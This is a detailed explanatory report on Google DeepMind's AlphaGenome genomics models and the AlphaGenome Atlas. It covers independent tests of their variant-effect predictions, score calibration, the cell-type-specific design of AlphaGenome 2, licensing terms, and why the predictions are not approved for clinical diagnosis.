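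When the researchers kept only factors with at least 200 positive examples, the gap between AlphaGenome and the new models shrank from 0.067 to 0.028 and was no longer statistically significant. However, a test on fewer factors is less likely to detect a real difference.

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* compares predictions for rs6983267, the variant linked to colorectal cancer, with ADASTRA, a database of allele-specific binding. ARGUS builds on the same models as the Atlas, so the comparison is also a small check of the Atlas. If a cell has a G on one chromosome and a T on the other, researchers can count how often a transcription factor attaches to each version. Both versions are in the same nucleus, so differences between people or cell cultures can't explain an imbalance.

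| Factor | Largest predicted change in the Atlas | Measured difference between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| FOXA1 | 0.463 | Significant, in 15 experiments |
| KLF6 | 0.240 | No data |
| SP1 | 0.206 | No data |
| RAD21 | 0.107 | Not significant, in 5 experiments |

Of the four factors, the Atlas predicts the largest change for FOXA1, the only one with a confirmed difference in binding between the two versions. The ARGUS models missed this difference, giving both versions a 99.5% probability of FOXA1 binding. But this is a single variant, and only two of the four factors have measurements. The comparison also covers only the size of the change, not whether AlphaGenome predicted stronger binding to the correct version.

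### Comparing scores between genes

A geneticist with candidate variants near several genes needs to know whether a score of 0.1 at one gene means the same as 0.1 at another. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint by a single researcher, concludes that it does not. The researcher took reporter-assay measurements by Kircher and colleagues for 20,549 single-letter variants in 15 promoters and enhancers, and scored the same variants with AlphaGenome's RNA predictions. For each promoter or enhancer, the researcher then calculated

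ratio = spread of predicted effects / spread of measured effects

The spread is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical value lies from the middle one. On a perfectly calibrated scale the ratio would be 1 everywhere. These are six of the 15 results:

| Gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 |
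| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.45 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 |

The median ratio was 2.26 within 500 letters of a gene's start and 0.10 beyond 10,000 letters. The ratio tended to fall with distance (correlation −0.80). A score of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in the *HBB* promoter, where it is about a seventh of the typical spread, but extreme in the *SORT1* enhancer, where it is more than 12 times the spread.

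#### Is the reporter assay a fair standard?

Some of this pattern would appear even if AlphaGenome were perfect. In a reporter assay, an enhancer sits right beside the gene it controls and has no competition from others. In the genome, a gene may have many enhancers, and a change to one of them has a smaller effect. For small percentage changes,

change in the gene's activity ≈ *c* × change in the enhancer's activity

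where *c* is the share of the gene's activity that the enhancer supplies. If *c* is 0.1, a variant that weakens the enhancer by 10% lowers the gene's activity by only 1%. A perfect model would then have a ratio of 0.10, which happens to be the median for the distant enhancers.

Experimental noise also lowers the ratio. Random error in the measurements, which the predictions don't have, keeps the measured spread well above zero even where hardly any letter matters. The measured spread for the *MYC* enhancer is among the smallest in the study and may be mostly noise.

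Neither explanation works well for *SORT1*. Its enhancer has a measured spread as large as that of the *LDLR* promoter, and a ratio of 0.03 would be correct only if the enhancer supplied about 3% of the gene's activity. Geneticists have known since 2010 that a common variant in this enhancer strongly affects *SORT1* activity in the liver, so AlphaGenome probably underestimates the enhancer's importance.

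The scoring method may partly explain the high ratios near genes. For each variant, the researcher took the largest predicted change across about 400 RNA tracks, while each experiment used one type of cell. The largest of 400 values will often come from a tissue where the gene is unusually sensitive. Google DeepMind staff recommend using the largest value rather than the average because averaging dilutes the signal, so the averaged scores in the nerve-cell study may have put AlphaGenome at a disadvantage.

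The sample is small, with only five elements more than 10,000 letters from their gene, so the size of the error for distant enhancers is very uncertain. Its direction is well supported, because Avsec and colleagues found the same underestimate with CRISPR interference, which tests enhancers in their normal place.

#### One threshold for every gene

When the researcher pooled all 20,549 variants and ranked them by the size of their raw scores, the auROC for finding those with a measurable effect was about 0.56. The calibration preprint attributes this low value to scores being on different scales at different genes. If that were the main cause, rescaling the scores at each gene should have helped a lot, but it raised the auROC only to 0.59. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.08 to +0.14, so rescaling may not have helped at all.

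A likelier cause is that AlphaGenome's RNA predictions ranked the variants poorly even within a single promoter or enhancer. Correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, with a median of 0.19. On the CAGI5 contest, which drew on the same set of experiments, Avsec and colleagues reached an average correlation of 0.57 using accessibility predictions. The two averages are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the choice of RNA predictions explains much of the poor result.

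Accessibility scores also seem to depend less on distance from a gene's promoter. In a separate check on 4,800 control variants, the spread of RNA scores shrank about 25-fold between the promoter and a point 100,000 letters away, while the spread of accessibility scores only halved. Accessibility scores are therefore a better starting point for comparing variants in the enhancers of different genes, although they don't show which gene an enhancer controls.

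Quantile scores don't correct for distance, because they compare a variant with common variants at all distances from genes. A small raw score in a distant enhancer therefore becomes a small quantile score. A fairer comparison would use control variants at a similar distance from the same gene. AVI can't correct for distance directly either, because distance from the gene isn't one of its 18 inputs.

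#### The *TERT* mutation

The preprint's best-known example is C228T, a mutation in the *TERT* promoter that occurs in many cancers. It creates a binding site for transcription factors and so reactivates *TERT*, which helps cancer cells keep dividing. In brain-cancer cells, C228T had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in the promoter. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it raises the gene's activity but ranked its effect 14th.

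The mutation ranked 14th out of 777 variants, which is in the top 2%. The preprint treats this as a failure, but a team would find the mutation if it tested the top 20 variants rather than only the top ten.

The position of C228T differs by 115 letters between two versions of the reference genome. When the researcher entered the position from the older version, AlphaGenome's online service returned a score without warning that the reference letter in the request did not match the genome at that point. Users can catch this error by checking the letter themselves before they trust a score.

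### Variants behind ageing clocks

Quantile scores caused a different problem in *GIA*, Lim's (2026) study of epigenetic clocks. These clocks estimate a person's age from methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at selected sites. Lim found that inherited variants influence methylation at 62.7% of the sites that 13 clocks use, compared with 39.6% of similar sites that they don't use.

Lim then used AlphaGenome to score 15 variants associated with the most widely shared clock sites, and 15 matched variants associated with methylation elsewhere. None of ten summaries of the predictions for blood differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple tests. The result is weak evidence about AlphaGenome's accuracy because the groups were small, every variant in both was already associated with methylation, and AlphaGenome doesn't predict methylation.

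The study illustrates the problem with picking the most extreme quantile from many tracks. All 15 clock variants had at least one RNA quantile of 0.95 or more, so these scores did not help choose between them. Lim ranked the variants by raw accessibility and transcription factor scores instead. The top-ranked variant lies in the gene *FHL2*, and AlphaGenome predicts that it makes the DNA about three times as accessible in certain blood-forming cells. No experiment has tested this prediction, and Lim presents it only as a reason to study the variant further.

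### Predicting differences between people

AlphaGenome's users may also want to know which of two people has the more active copy of a gene. Models can predict activity well across genes and still fail at this, as a made-up example shows:

| Gene | Measured in Ana, Ben and Carla | Predicted for Ana, Ben and Carla |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 12 | 12, 11, 10 |
| B | 100, 110, 120 | 120, 110, 100 |
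| C | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 | 1,200, 1,100, 1,000 |

The model ranks the three genes correctly within each person, but for each gene it ranks the three people in exactly the wrong order. A test that compares genes would hardly detect this problem, because the genes in this example differ a hundredfold and the people by only 20%.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested four models of the time, including Enformer, using DNA and RNA measurements from the same people (*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*). The models explained little of the variation in gene expression between people and often got the direction of the differences wrong. Sasse and colleagues found the same weakness in Enformer that year, using data from 839 people.

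Wrong directions are especially damaging here. Suppose one variant accounts for 16% of the variation in a gene's activity between people. A model that uses only this variant will have a correlation of √0.16 = 0.4 with measured activity if it gets the direction right and −0.4 if it gets it wrong. The predicted size makes no difference. If the model gets the direction right for 80% of such genes, its average correlation is

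0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24

The size of predicted effects matters when several variants affect the same gene, because the model has to add them up. Suppose a person has a promoter variant and a distant enhancer variant that each actually raise the gene's activity by 0.2 units. With the median ratios from the calibration preprint, the model would predict 0.45 for the promoter variant and 0.02 for the enhancer variant. Its ranking of people by the gene's activity would then depend almost entirely on the promoter variant.

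In the developers' tests, AlphaGenome predicted the direction of eQTL effects better than Borzoi did, so it may do better than the models of 2023. But its predictions of effect size are weak, and it was trained on the reference genome rather than on differences between people.

### What outside geneticists say

When the AlphaGenome paper appeared in January 2026, Xianghua Li of King's College London said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome* that each of the model's predictions is as good as those of the best existing tools "but not better". Li said the main advance is combining them in one system. This assessment fits the splicing results in the *DNM1* screen, where AlphaGenome, SpliceAI and Pangolin were almost level. It seems too harsh for transcription factor binding, given the results in *DeepVRegulome*.

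Robert Goldstone of the Francis Crick Institute in London was more enthusiastic and expected AlphaGenome to replace older splicing tools immediately. However, laboratories have little reason to switch based on the *DNM1* results. Kristian Helin, who heads the Institute of Cancer Research in London, said the model predicts overall gene activity well but that regulation specific to a cell type "remains an important challenge".

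Lehner reported that the Wellcome Sanger Institute had tested AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments and that it performed "very well", but called it "far from perfect". The other outside tests used far fewer measurements, but Lehner's comment included no scores. Lehner also declared some research funding from Google DeepMind. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London would treat the developers' results as "promising rather than final" until more groups reproduce them and researchers test the model on datasets specified in advance.

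The Atlas did not change the underlying predictions, so these cautions also apply to it. Much of the praise at its September launch was for its convenience. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told *Scientific American* that his laboratory could now look up predictions without computing anything ("New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases"). Greg Findlay, a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute, said in *Live Science* that the Atlas "looks like a great resource" ("Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research").

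## AlphaGenome 2 and prediction for particular cell types

A piece of intestine contains muscle, nerves, cells that absorb food, cells that make mucus, and a small number of immune cells called macrophages. A laboratory that grinds up the tissue and measures its RNA gets an average over all of them. Biologists call this bulk data, and it can hide what happens in the rarer cells. For example, a variant might double a gene's activity in macrophages only. If macrophages make up 5% of the cells, and the gene is equally active in every cell without the variant, the average rises by only 5%. The log₂ ratio of activity with the variant to activity without it is then 1 in the macrophages and 0.07 in the tissue as a whole.

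The first AlphaGenome was trained mostly on data from bulk tissues and cell lines. It predicts only a fixed list of tracks and does not distinguish well between closely related cell types. These limits matter most for variants that act in only one cell state.

Single-cell sequencing measures the RNA of each cell separately. Projects such as the Human Cell Atlas have used it to catalogue cells from across the body, in development and in disease. These atlases can show which genes a macrophage uses, for example, but they usually include too few donors to show how a particular variant changes the activity of those genes. Twenty donors have 40 copies of each chromosome between them, so a variant with a frequency of 5% would appear only about twice. AlphaGenome 2 learns from the atlases how DNA sequence relates to gene activity in each cell type, then predicts a variant's effect from the sequence.

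### One cell type at a time

Like the first model, AlphaGenome 2 takes in a million letters of DNA and a species label. It also takes in a condition, which is a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state. The first model predicted the results of thousands of experiments at once, while AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions for one condition per run, as Europa Press' *Google presenta AlphaGenome 2, un modelo que predice el impacto del ADN* (2026) explains.

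Inside the network, the condition is an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until similar cell types have similar lists. The embedding acts through adaptive normalisation layers. In their usual form, these replace each number *h* that describes a stretch of DNA with

*γ* × (*h* − mean) / SD + *β*

The mean and standard deviation (SD) put *h* on a standard scale. The network computes *γ* and *β* from the embedding, so they differ between cell types.

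In this made-up example, *h* measures how well the DNA matches the motif of a transcription factor that is abundant only in activated T cells. On the standard scale, *h* is 2.0 with the reference letter and 0.5 with a variant that damages the motif. The value of *β* is 0.

| Condition | *γ* | Reference | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting T cell | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Activated T cell | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | −2.25 |

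Both rows have the same DNA and variant, but the change that reaches the later layers is more than seven times as large in the activated cell.

These adjustments run through the whole network, starting in the earliest layers. In the first model, all tissues shared almost everything before the final weighted sum, including the transformer layers that pass information between distant stretches of DNA. An enhancer that is open only in activated T cells should affect its gene only in those cells, and a correction at the final sum comes too late to capture this. Other groups had already trained models on single-cell data or given them a condition as input. According to Gayoso and colleagues, neither step alone had clearly improved on Borzoi or the first AlphaGenome, and they attribute their gains to combining early conditioning with more training data.

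The drawback is that this takes more computing. Because the condition affects even the first layers, comparing 300 cell types means running the whole network 300 times on the same DNA, while the first model predicts all its tracks in one run.

### The training data and the four stages

The developers trained AlphaGenome 2 on bulk data, as they had the first model, and added 3,977 single-cell tracks from 36 studies of human and mouse cells. Each is a "pseudobulk" track, which adds up the signal from all the cells of one type in a study. A single cell yields only a patchy record of its RNA, so the sum is much more reliable. The tracks cover RNA and chromatin accessibility, and many of the studies measured both. The developers also added data for 185 human tissues and cell types on DNA methylation, which the first model doesn't predict.

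Different laboratories often use different names for the same cells. The developers matched every data set to a standard vocabulary, so that all the measurements of one cell type, from whatever study, belong to the same condition. Training then had four stages:

| Stage | What training adjusts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The whole network and an embedding for each condition | Eight models with different random starts |
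| Condition refinement | Only the embeddings and the layers that apply them | Eight teachers |
| Distillation | A new model that learns to match the teachers' average on mutated DNA | One student |
| Post-training | A link from single-cell RNA data to the embeddings | A student that accepts new cell states |

The second stage keeps the rest of the network fixed, so it sharpens the predicted differences between cell types without changing what the network has learned about DNA in general. The third stage works like the first model's distillation, but with eight teachers instead of 64.

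The last stage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the input from that list. The input is the gene activity of one human cell, and the training cells come from a pool of 107 million profiles. The list describes the cell's state, but the DNA model can't use it directly. Post-training therefore teaches the system to translate the list into a condition embedding, while the DNA model stays frozen.

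### New cell states without retraining

A researcher can now specify a condition by choosing one from the catalogue or by supplying RNA data from their own cells, from which the encoder computes the embedding. The second way needs no further training. To use the first AlphaGenome on a new single-cell data set, a researcher would have had to fine-tune it, that is, train it further on that data.

Google says a few dozen cells are enough for the encoder to match or beat models trained directly on the data set in question, Europa Press reports. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If sequencing detects an average of 0.5 RNA copies of a gene per cell, about 61% of cells will show none, even though the gene is active. Forty cells should give about 20 copies, with a random error of about 4.5. That is still imprecise for one gene, but the encoder uses thousands of genes together.

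The developers tested this on cells from a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine study that were not in the model's training data. AlphaGenome 2 distinguished vaccine-activated T cells from resting ones, according to Лищук (2026) in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*. The model also predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disrupts gene activity more in the activated cells.

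The first result is unsurprising, because activation changes the activity of many genes and the model received that information. The second is the kind of prediction biologists want, because it concerns a variant in a cell state hardly covered by the first model's training data, which came mostly from untreated cells. To confirm this prediction, a laboratory would have to compare the two versions of the variant in both resting and activated T cells.

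### Filling in an experiment that nobody ran

Laboratories have measured RNA in far more cell types than they have measured accessibility or methylation. AlphaGenome 2 can predict some of the missing measurements because it represents conditions separately from the parts of the network that produce each type of output. It can therefore combine any type of output with any condition, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

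In another made-up example, with one motif and one nearby gene, two cell types have both measurements and a third has only the RNA measurement.

| Cell type | RNA from the gene | Signal at the motif | Accessibility at the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrophage | 14 (measured) | 3.0 | 30 (measured) |
| Liver cell | 4 (measured) | 0.5 | 5 (measured) |
| Rare immune cell | 8 (measured) | 1.5 | 15 (predicted) |

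From the first two rows, the model learns that RNA is 2 + 4 × signal and that accessibility is 10 × signal. For the rare cell, training on RNA sets the embedding so that the signal is 1.5, because 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 8. The rule for accessibility then gives 10 × 1.5 = 15. If a variant halved the signal, predicted accessibility would fall from 15 to 7.5, a score of about −1. The model can make this prediction even though no laboratory has measured accessibility in that cell type.

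The real model infers the embedding from many genes, but it has the same weakness because it relies on RNA to reflect the state of the DNA, and sometimes RNA does not. The repressors that Zeitlinger and Weilert studied keep a gene switched off while leaving DNA open. Low RNA could then cause the model to wrongly predict closed DNA, unless the sequence or the activity of other genes revealed the repressor.

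Agreement between predicted accessibility and RNA is much weaker evidence when the accessibility track was imputed from RNA data. The first model had usually learned the two from separate experiments on a tissue. A researcher who finds a striking prediction supported by both should first check whether the catalogue has measured accessibility data for the cell type.

### Causal variants in 28 types of immune cell

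The main test used TenK10K, an Australian-led project that combines whole genomes with single-cell RNA data from the blood of a large group of people, which lets researchers find eQTLs separately in each cell type. The data cover 28 types of immune cell, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026).

| Result on TenK10K | AlphaGenome 2 | First model, fine-tuned on single-cell data |
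|---|---|---|
| Causal variants recovered | 30% | 16% |
| Directional effects recovered | 43% | 23% |

The comparison is fairly demanding because the first model had received extra training on single-cell data. AlphaGenome 2 also beat models that other groups had designed specifically for single-cell data.

The first row gives recall at 90% precision. For every 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would find 300 and wrongly flag about 33 others, since 300 is 90% of 333. The first model would find 160 and wrongly flag about 18. A laboratory that followed up every flagged variant would find nearly twice as many causal variants with the new model, and the same share of its experiments would test false positives.

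The second row concerns whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. The figure is probably the share of effects for which the model predicts a direction at some fixed, high accuracy, like the 41% that the first model reached on GTEx. It can't be the plain share of correct answers, because random guessing would get 50%. The two tests use different data, so the similar numbers don't mean that the models are equally good.

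#### The other 70%

AlphaGenome 2 misses 700 of every 1,000 causal variants at this level of precision. It still gives them scores, but the scores are too low to stand out from those of harmless variants. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a variant has no effect. How weak depends on the mix of variants, and one possible mix is 1,000 causal variants among 10,000:

| Group | Variants | Causal | Share causal |
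|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Flagged by AlphaGenome 2 | 333 | 300 | 90% |
| Not flagged | 9,667 | 700 | 7.2% |

If a variant has a 10% chance of being causal beforehand, that chance rises to 90% if it is flagged and falls only to 7.2% if it isn't. With the first model, the chance for an unflagged variant would be 8.6%. The improvement is large for finding promising variants but slight for ruling variants out.

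Some of the 700 may not be real misses, because the "causal" labels come from statistical analysis and are sometimes wrong. Others probably have small effects or lie in distant enhancers, where the first model was weakest.

The 90% precision also depends on the test's ratio of causal to harmless variants, and may not hold elsewhere. In the example, the model wrongly flags 33 of 9,000 harmless variants. If each causal variant had forty harmless neighbours, there would be 40,000 harmless variants for every 1,000 causal ones. The same threshold would then produce about 148 false alarms alongside the 300 correct results, and precision would fall to 67%.

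The 30% refers to common effects on gene activity in blood cells, not to the share of disease-causing variants that AlphaGenome 2 can find. Much less data is available for checking the model's predictions in tissues that are hard to sample, such as the brain.

### An 18-month search, repeated in half an hour

James Lee, an immunologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, leads a group that studies inflammatory bowel disease. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, the group explained why a region of the genome with no protein-coding genes is associated with disease. A variant in the region strengthens an enhancer in macrophages, and the enhancer overactivates a distant gene, *ETS2*, which promotes inflammation.

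Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 seven candidate variants from this region. According to 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, the model identified the correct one, as well as the gene and the type of immune cell. Lee told *Nature*'s news team that the calculation took 30 minutes, while the group's experiments took a year and a half.

Lee is well placed to judge whether the answer is right, because the group had already found it. But Lee was commenting on Google DeepMind's calculation, not on personal experience of using the model. The two times also aren't directly comparable, because the experiments established that the variant has this effect in living cells, while the calculation only predicted it. Even if the model had given its answer before 2024, researchers would still have needed to do much of the laboratory work before relying on it.

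This case provides the same kind of evidence of accuracy as the *TAL1* mutations used to check the first model. A random guess would pick the right variant one time in seven, and would be much less likely to get the gene and cell type right as well. The developers trained AlphaGenome 2 on the reference genome, so it could not simply have memorised the variant's effect. However, they knew the answer when they chose the example. Testing the model on every region where laboratories have identified the causal variant, including those where it fails, would give a fairer estimate of its success rate.

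According to 文婷, Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, thinks the most exciting thing about the model is that it adapts to new single-cell data without retraining, even when there are only a few cells. This is an expert's opinion of what the tool could be used for, not a test result, and the Human Cell Atlas supplied some of the model's training data.

### Enhancers, genes and seven million variants

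An enhancer may control a gene in macrophages and do nothing in liver cells, so a list of enhancers and their genes is only useful if it names the cell type. One way to find these links is to run in silico mutagenesis on the enhancer for each condition.

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 achieves state-of-the-art performance at linking distant enhancers to genes, beating both the fine-tuned first model and specialised single-cell models. It is hard to stand out at this task because the first model had already almost matched a specialised tool in a cell line that both were trained on data from. A gain in cell types with little laboratory data would be more useful to researchers, who have few other ways to find the links there. The developers have used AlphaGenome 2 to predict links across the whole genome for different families of cells.

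They have also scored nearly 7 million variants, some common and some associated with traits in GWAS, across hundreds of human cell types. The results are meant to suggest which variant in a region is causal, which gene it affects, in which direction and in which cells. 文婷 mentions type 2 diabetes as one disease for which Google has used the model to narrow down the candidates.

As with the first model's thousands of tracks, a variant's highest score may be in a cell type unrelated to the disease. The evidence is stronger if candidate variants from several separate regions linked to the same disease all score highest in the same cell type. That pattern would rarely arise by chance, although very active or well-measured cell types might appear too often for technical reasons.

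### What AlphaGenome Atlas still rests on

The Atlas's 9 billion predictions come from the first AlphaGenome model. Google DeepMind introduced the database two months before AlphaGenome 2, and Scientific American described it then as based on the model released in 2025. Лищук, writing the day after AlphaGenome 2 came out, still describes the Atlas as an addition to the first version.

The scores for 7 million variants are therefore a separate resource, and they cover less than 0.1% as many variants. Computing time is a likely reason for the difference, because each combination of variant and cell type needs its own run of the network. With 300 cell types, 7 million variants require 2.1 billion runs, and 9 billion variants would require 2.7 trillion.

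A team with a rare-disease patient can look up almost any single-letter variant in the Atlas, including one that nobody has seen before. However, the Atlas predictions come from the first model, which has limited ability to distinguish related cell types. A team studying a common disease can use the newer scores from AlphaGenome 2, but anyone who wants that model's prediction for a rare variant has to run it. AVI's ten AlphaGenome inputs also come from the first model, so AlphaGenome 2's better results on TenK10K do not make AVI scores more accurate.

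### Tests still to come

The accuracy figures for AlphaGenome 2 come from Google DeepMind. The model was less than a month old at the start of December 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

It would be useful to test AlphaGenome 2 on cells from people of different ancestries. Newzroom dot Africa notes that Google DeepMind's public materials don't specify how many of the training cells came from people of African ancestry. It also cites a review that found more than 90% of GWAS published by 2023 studied people of European descent. AlphaGenome 2 can score a variant found only in African populations, but lists of common and trait-associated variants depend on whom geneticists have studied, so the 7 million scores may leave out many variants that matter in Africa. Single-cell eQTLs from African donors would show whether the model is as accurate for them as it is for the people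 in TenK10K.

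## Access, licences and clinical use

Google DeepMind lets non-commercial researchers use AlphaGenome and the Atlas for free, but companies have to pay. It forbids anyone from using them to diagnose or treat patients.

### Ways to get the predictions

| Route | What it provides | What the user needs | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas website | Predictions, AVI scores, attributions and motifs | A web browser | Non-commercial users |
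| Atlas downloads | AVI scores, attributions and splicing scores for SNVs | Up to 393 GB of storage and some programming | Non-commercial users |
| Programming interface (API) | Both models and the Atlas | Some knowledge of Python | Non-commercial users |
| Model weights | The first model | A powerful graphics processor | Non-commercial users |
| Google Cloud | The first model | A paid licence and a rented processor | Companies |
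| Limited preview | AlphaGenome 2 | A place in the preview | Companies |

Switzerland Omics lists three Atlas files for download. The AVI scores take up 88.5 GB, the splicing scores 20.6 GB, and the attributions that explain each AVI score 283.9 GB. Together they make up about 0.04% of the one-petabyte Atlas, so they leave out nearly all the predictions for particular tissues. A research team can still use them to label every single-letter variant in a patient's genome on its own computers, without sending the patient's data to Google.

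The API can also make new predictions, for example for two variants together. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends it for analyses that need thousands of predictions, though its speed varies with demand. For larger analyses, researchers can download the first model's weights from the website Hugging Face as soon as they accept the terms.

By January 2026, about 3,000 scientists in 160 countries had used the API, according to Pushmeet Kohli in Newswav. Newswav reported one million requests in total, whereas SiliconANGLE reported a million a day. The daily figure is more plausible, because a total of one million would be only about 330 requests per scientist in seven months. By 8 September 2026, the number of users had tripled to about 9,000 (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes*, 2026). This figure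 does not include visitors to the Atlas website, which opened that day.

### AlphaGenome 2 runs only on Google's servers

Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses, and the first model for reproducing published results, predicting PRO-cap, or scoring a variant in all tissues at once.

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaGenome 2's weights, according to Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology. Outside researchers therefore can't fine-tune the model or study its internal workings. They also can't keep a copy, so they may be unable to reproduce their own results if Google changes or withdraws the service.

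Non-commercial researchers can use AlphaGenome 2 through the API, while commercial research is limited to a small preview, according to *谷歌DeepMind发布AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Toolome could not confirm the commercial terms from a primary source.

### What companies can buy

A company can run the first AlphaGenome on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's documentation gives no price and refers customers to the sales team. The customer pays a licence fee and rents at least one machine with an Nvidia A100 or H100 processor. Scoring a variant takes up to a second, so one processor would need about seven weeks to score the four to five million variants in one person's genome. Most customers will therefore have to narrow the list first.

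The Atlas would save companies this work, but they may not be able to buy it yet. In September Google DeepMind promised commercial access on Google Cloud "soon", and Constantin (2026) noted in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* that the company had published no price. In late November its FAQs still directed commercial users to AlphaGenome on Google Cloud and did not mention a commercial version of the Atlas. By contrast, drugmakers can use the AlphaFold Database for free.

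Google Cloud customers also can't fine-tune the model on their own data. A university can fine-tune the downloaded weights for free, but it may not use the result commercially.

### Who counts as non-commercial

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) cover the first model's weights and the predictions people make with them. Individuals, universities, research institutes, non-profit organisations and government bodies may use both, but only for non-commercial purposes. Companies may not use either, even for non-commercial work, except in journalism.

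These rules also restrict universities that work with industry. A university laboratory may not run the model on behalf of a drug company or give the company the model's predictions. It may publish the predictions, and the company can then read them, but the laboratory must attach a notice that Google's terms apply to any further use.

Non-profit and government hospitals can use AlphaGenome to study the causes of disease, but for-profit hospitals can't use the free version. Neither kind may use the predictions to choose a patient's treatment, because Google bars users from relying on them for medical advice or for healthcare decisions that affect a person's well-being.

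Google can change the terms, usually with 14 days' notice, or stop offering the model, which is a risk for long projects. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), a researcher who loses access for breaking the rules must delete all predictions obtained through the API and make everyone who received them, except scientific journals, do the same.

### Training other models on the predictions

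Google has worded its limits on machine learning in different ways:

| Source of the predictions | Date of the wording | What users may not train |
|---|---|---|
| API | June 2025 | Models "similar to AlphaGenome" that predict the effects of variants |
| Downloaded weights | December 2025 | Any model, except as the terms expressly permit |
| API and Atlas | November 2026 | Any machine-learning model |

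The November wording, from the FAQs, is the broadest, so academic model builders should assume it applies to the API and the Atlas. On a plain reading, it rules out a new harmfulness score that learns from AVI alongside other evidence. Many existing scores are built this way, including AVI itself, which learns from AlphaMissense.

Academics have more freedom with the downloaded weights. They may modify the model and share the result with other non-commercial users. Google DeepMind also allows distilled models, as long as the same terms apply to them. Academics can still do work like the nerve-cell study by Salomon and colleagues, which added a new final stage to AlphaGenome's encoder.

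The code has a much looser licence, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Google DeepMind has also released the training data, except for the GTEx measurements, which it left out for licensing reasons. A company could therefore try to train its own version from scratch, if the data licences allow it.

### Clinical status

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use". A laboratory validates a test by showing that it gives correct and repeatable results for its intended purpose, while a regulator decides whether to approve it. Google Cloud, which charges for the model, also offers it for research only.

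The terms do not permit using the Atlas for even part of a clinical diagnosis, although SiliconANGLE writes that DeepMind describes it as a tool that should form only part of a diagnosis.

An outside researcher told the journal *Nature* that AlphaGenome's predictions will not replace laboratory experiments or the details of the individual case when doctors diagnose disease. The rules that diagnostic laboratories follow also do not allow such predictions to replace this evidence.

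### How laboratories weigh a prediction

Many laboratories classify variants under the 2015 guidelines of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The laboratory collects evidence, such as how common the variant is and whether relatives with the disease also carry it, and rates each piece as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. It then uses the combined evidence to assign the variant to one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

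The original guidelines treated computational predictions only as supporting evidence, the weakest level. Predictions from several programs counted as a single piece of evidence, even if they all agreed, because the programs rely on much of the same data.

Geneticists later turned the levels into points. Supporting evidence of harm is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is harmless earns negative points. Each point roughly doubles the odds that the variant causes disease:

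odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × 2.08^points

The fraction is based on a 10% chance of harm before the laboratory considers any evidence. One point raises this to about 19%. Six points raise it to 90%, enough for "likely pathogenic", and ten raise it to 99%, enough for "pathogenic".

### Why a score needs calibration

To give a score the right number of points, researchers first have to calibrate it on variants whose effects are already known. They compare how often harmful and harmless variants fall within each range of scores. This table uses made-up figures for AVI:

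| AVI | Share of harmful variants | Share of harmless variants | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 25% | 82% | 0.3 | Supporting, for harmless |
| 20 to 25 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | Supporting, for harmful |
| 25 to 30 | 25% | 5% | 5 | Moderate, for harmful |
| Above 30 | 20% | 1% | 20 | Strong, for harmful |

The ratio has to reach 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 18.7 for strong. Small samples make the ratio for the top range uncertain. If the 1% in the last row came from 10 of 1,000 harmless variants, the true ratio could be from about 11 to 42, and a careful laboratory would treat such scores as only moderate evidence.

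AVI's published scale can't replace this table, because it ranks variants against all possible SNVs and does not compare known harmful variants with harmless ones. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* says that variants with higher numbers are more likely to cause disease, which may be true on average, but a laboratory needs to know how much more likely. Google DeepMind's FAQs give no thresholds for converting AVI into ACMG/AMP evidence, and it is unclear whether any outside group has worked them out.

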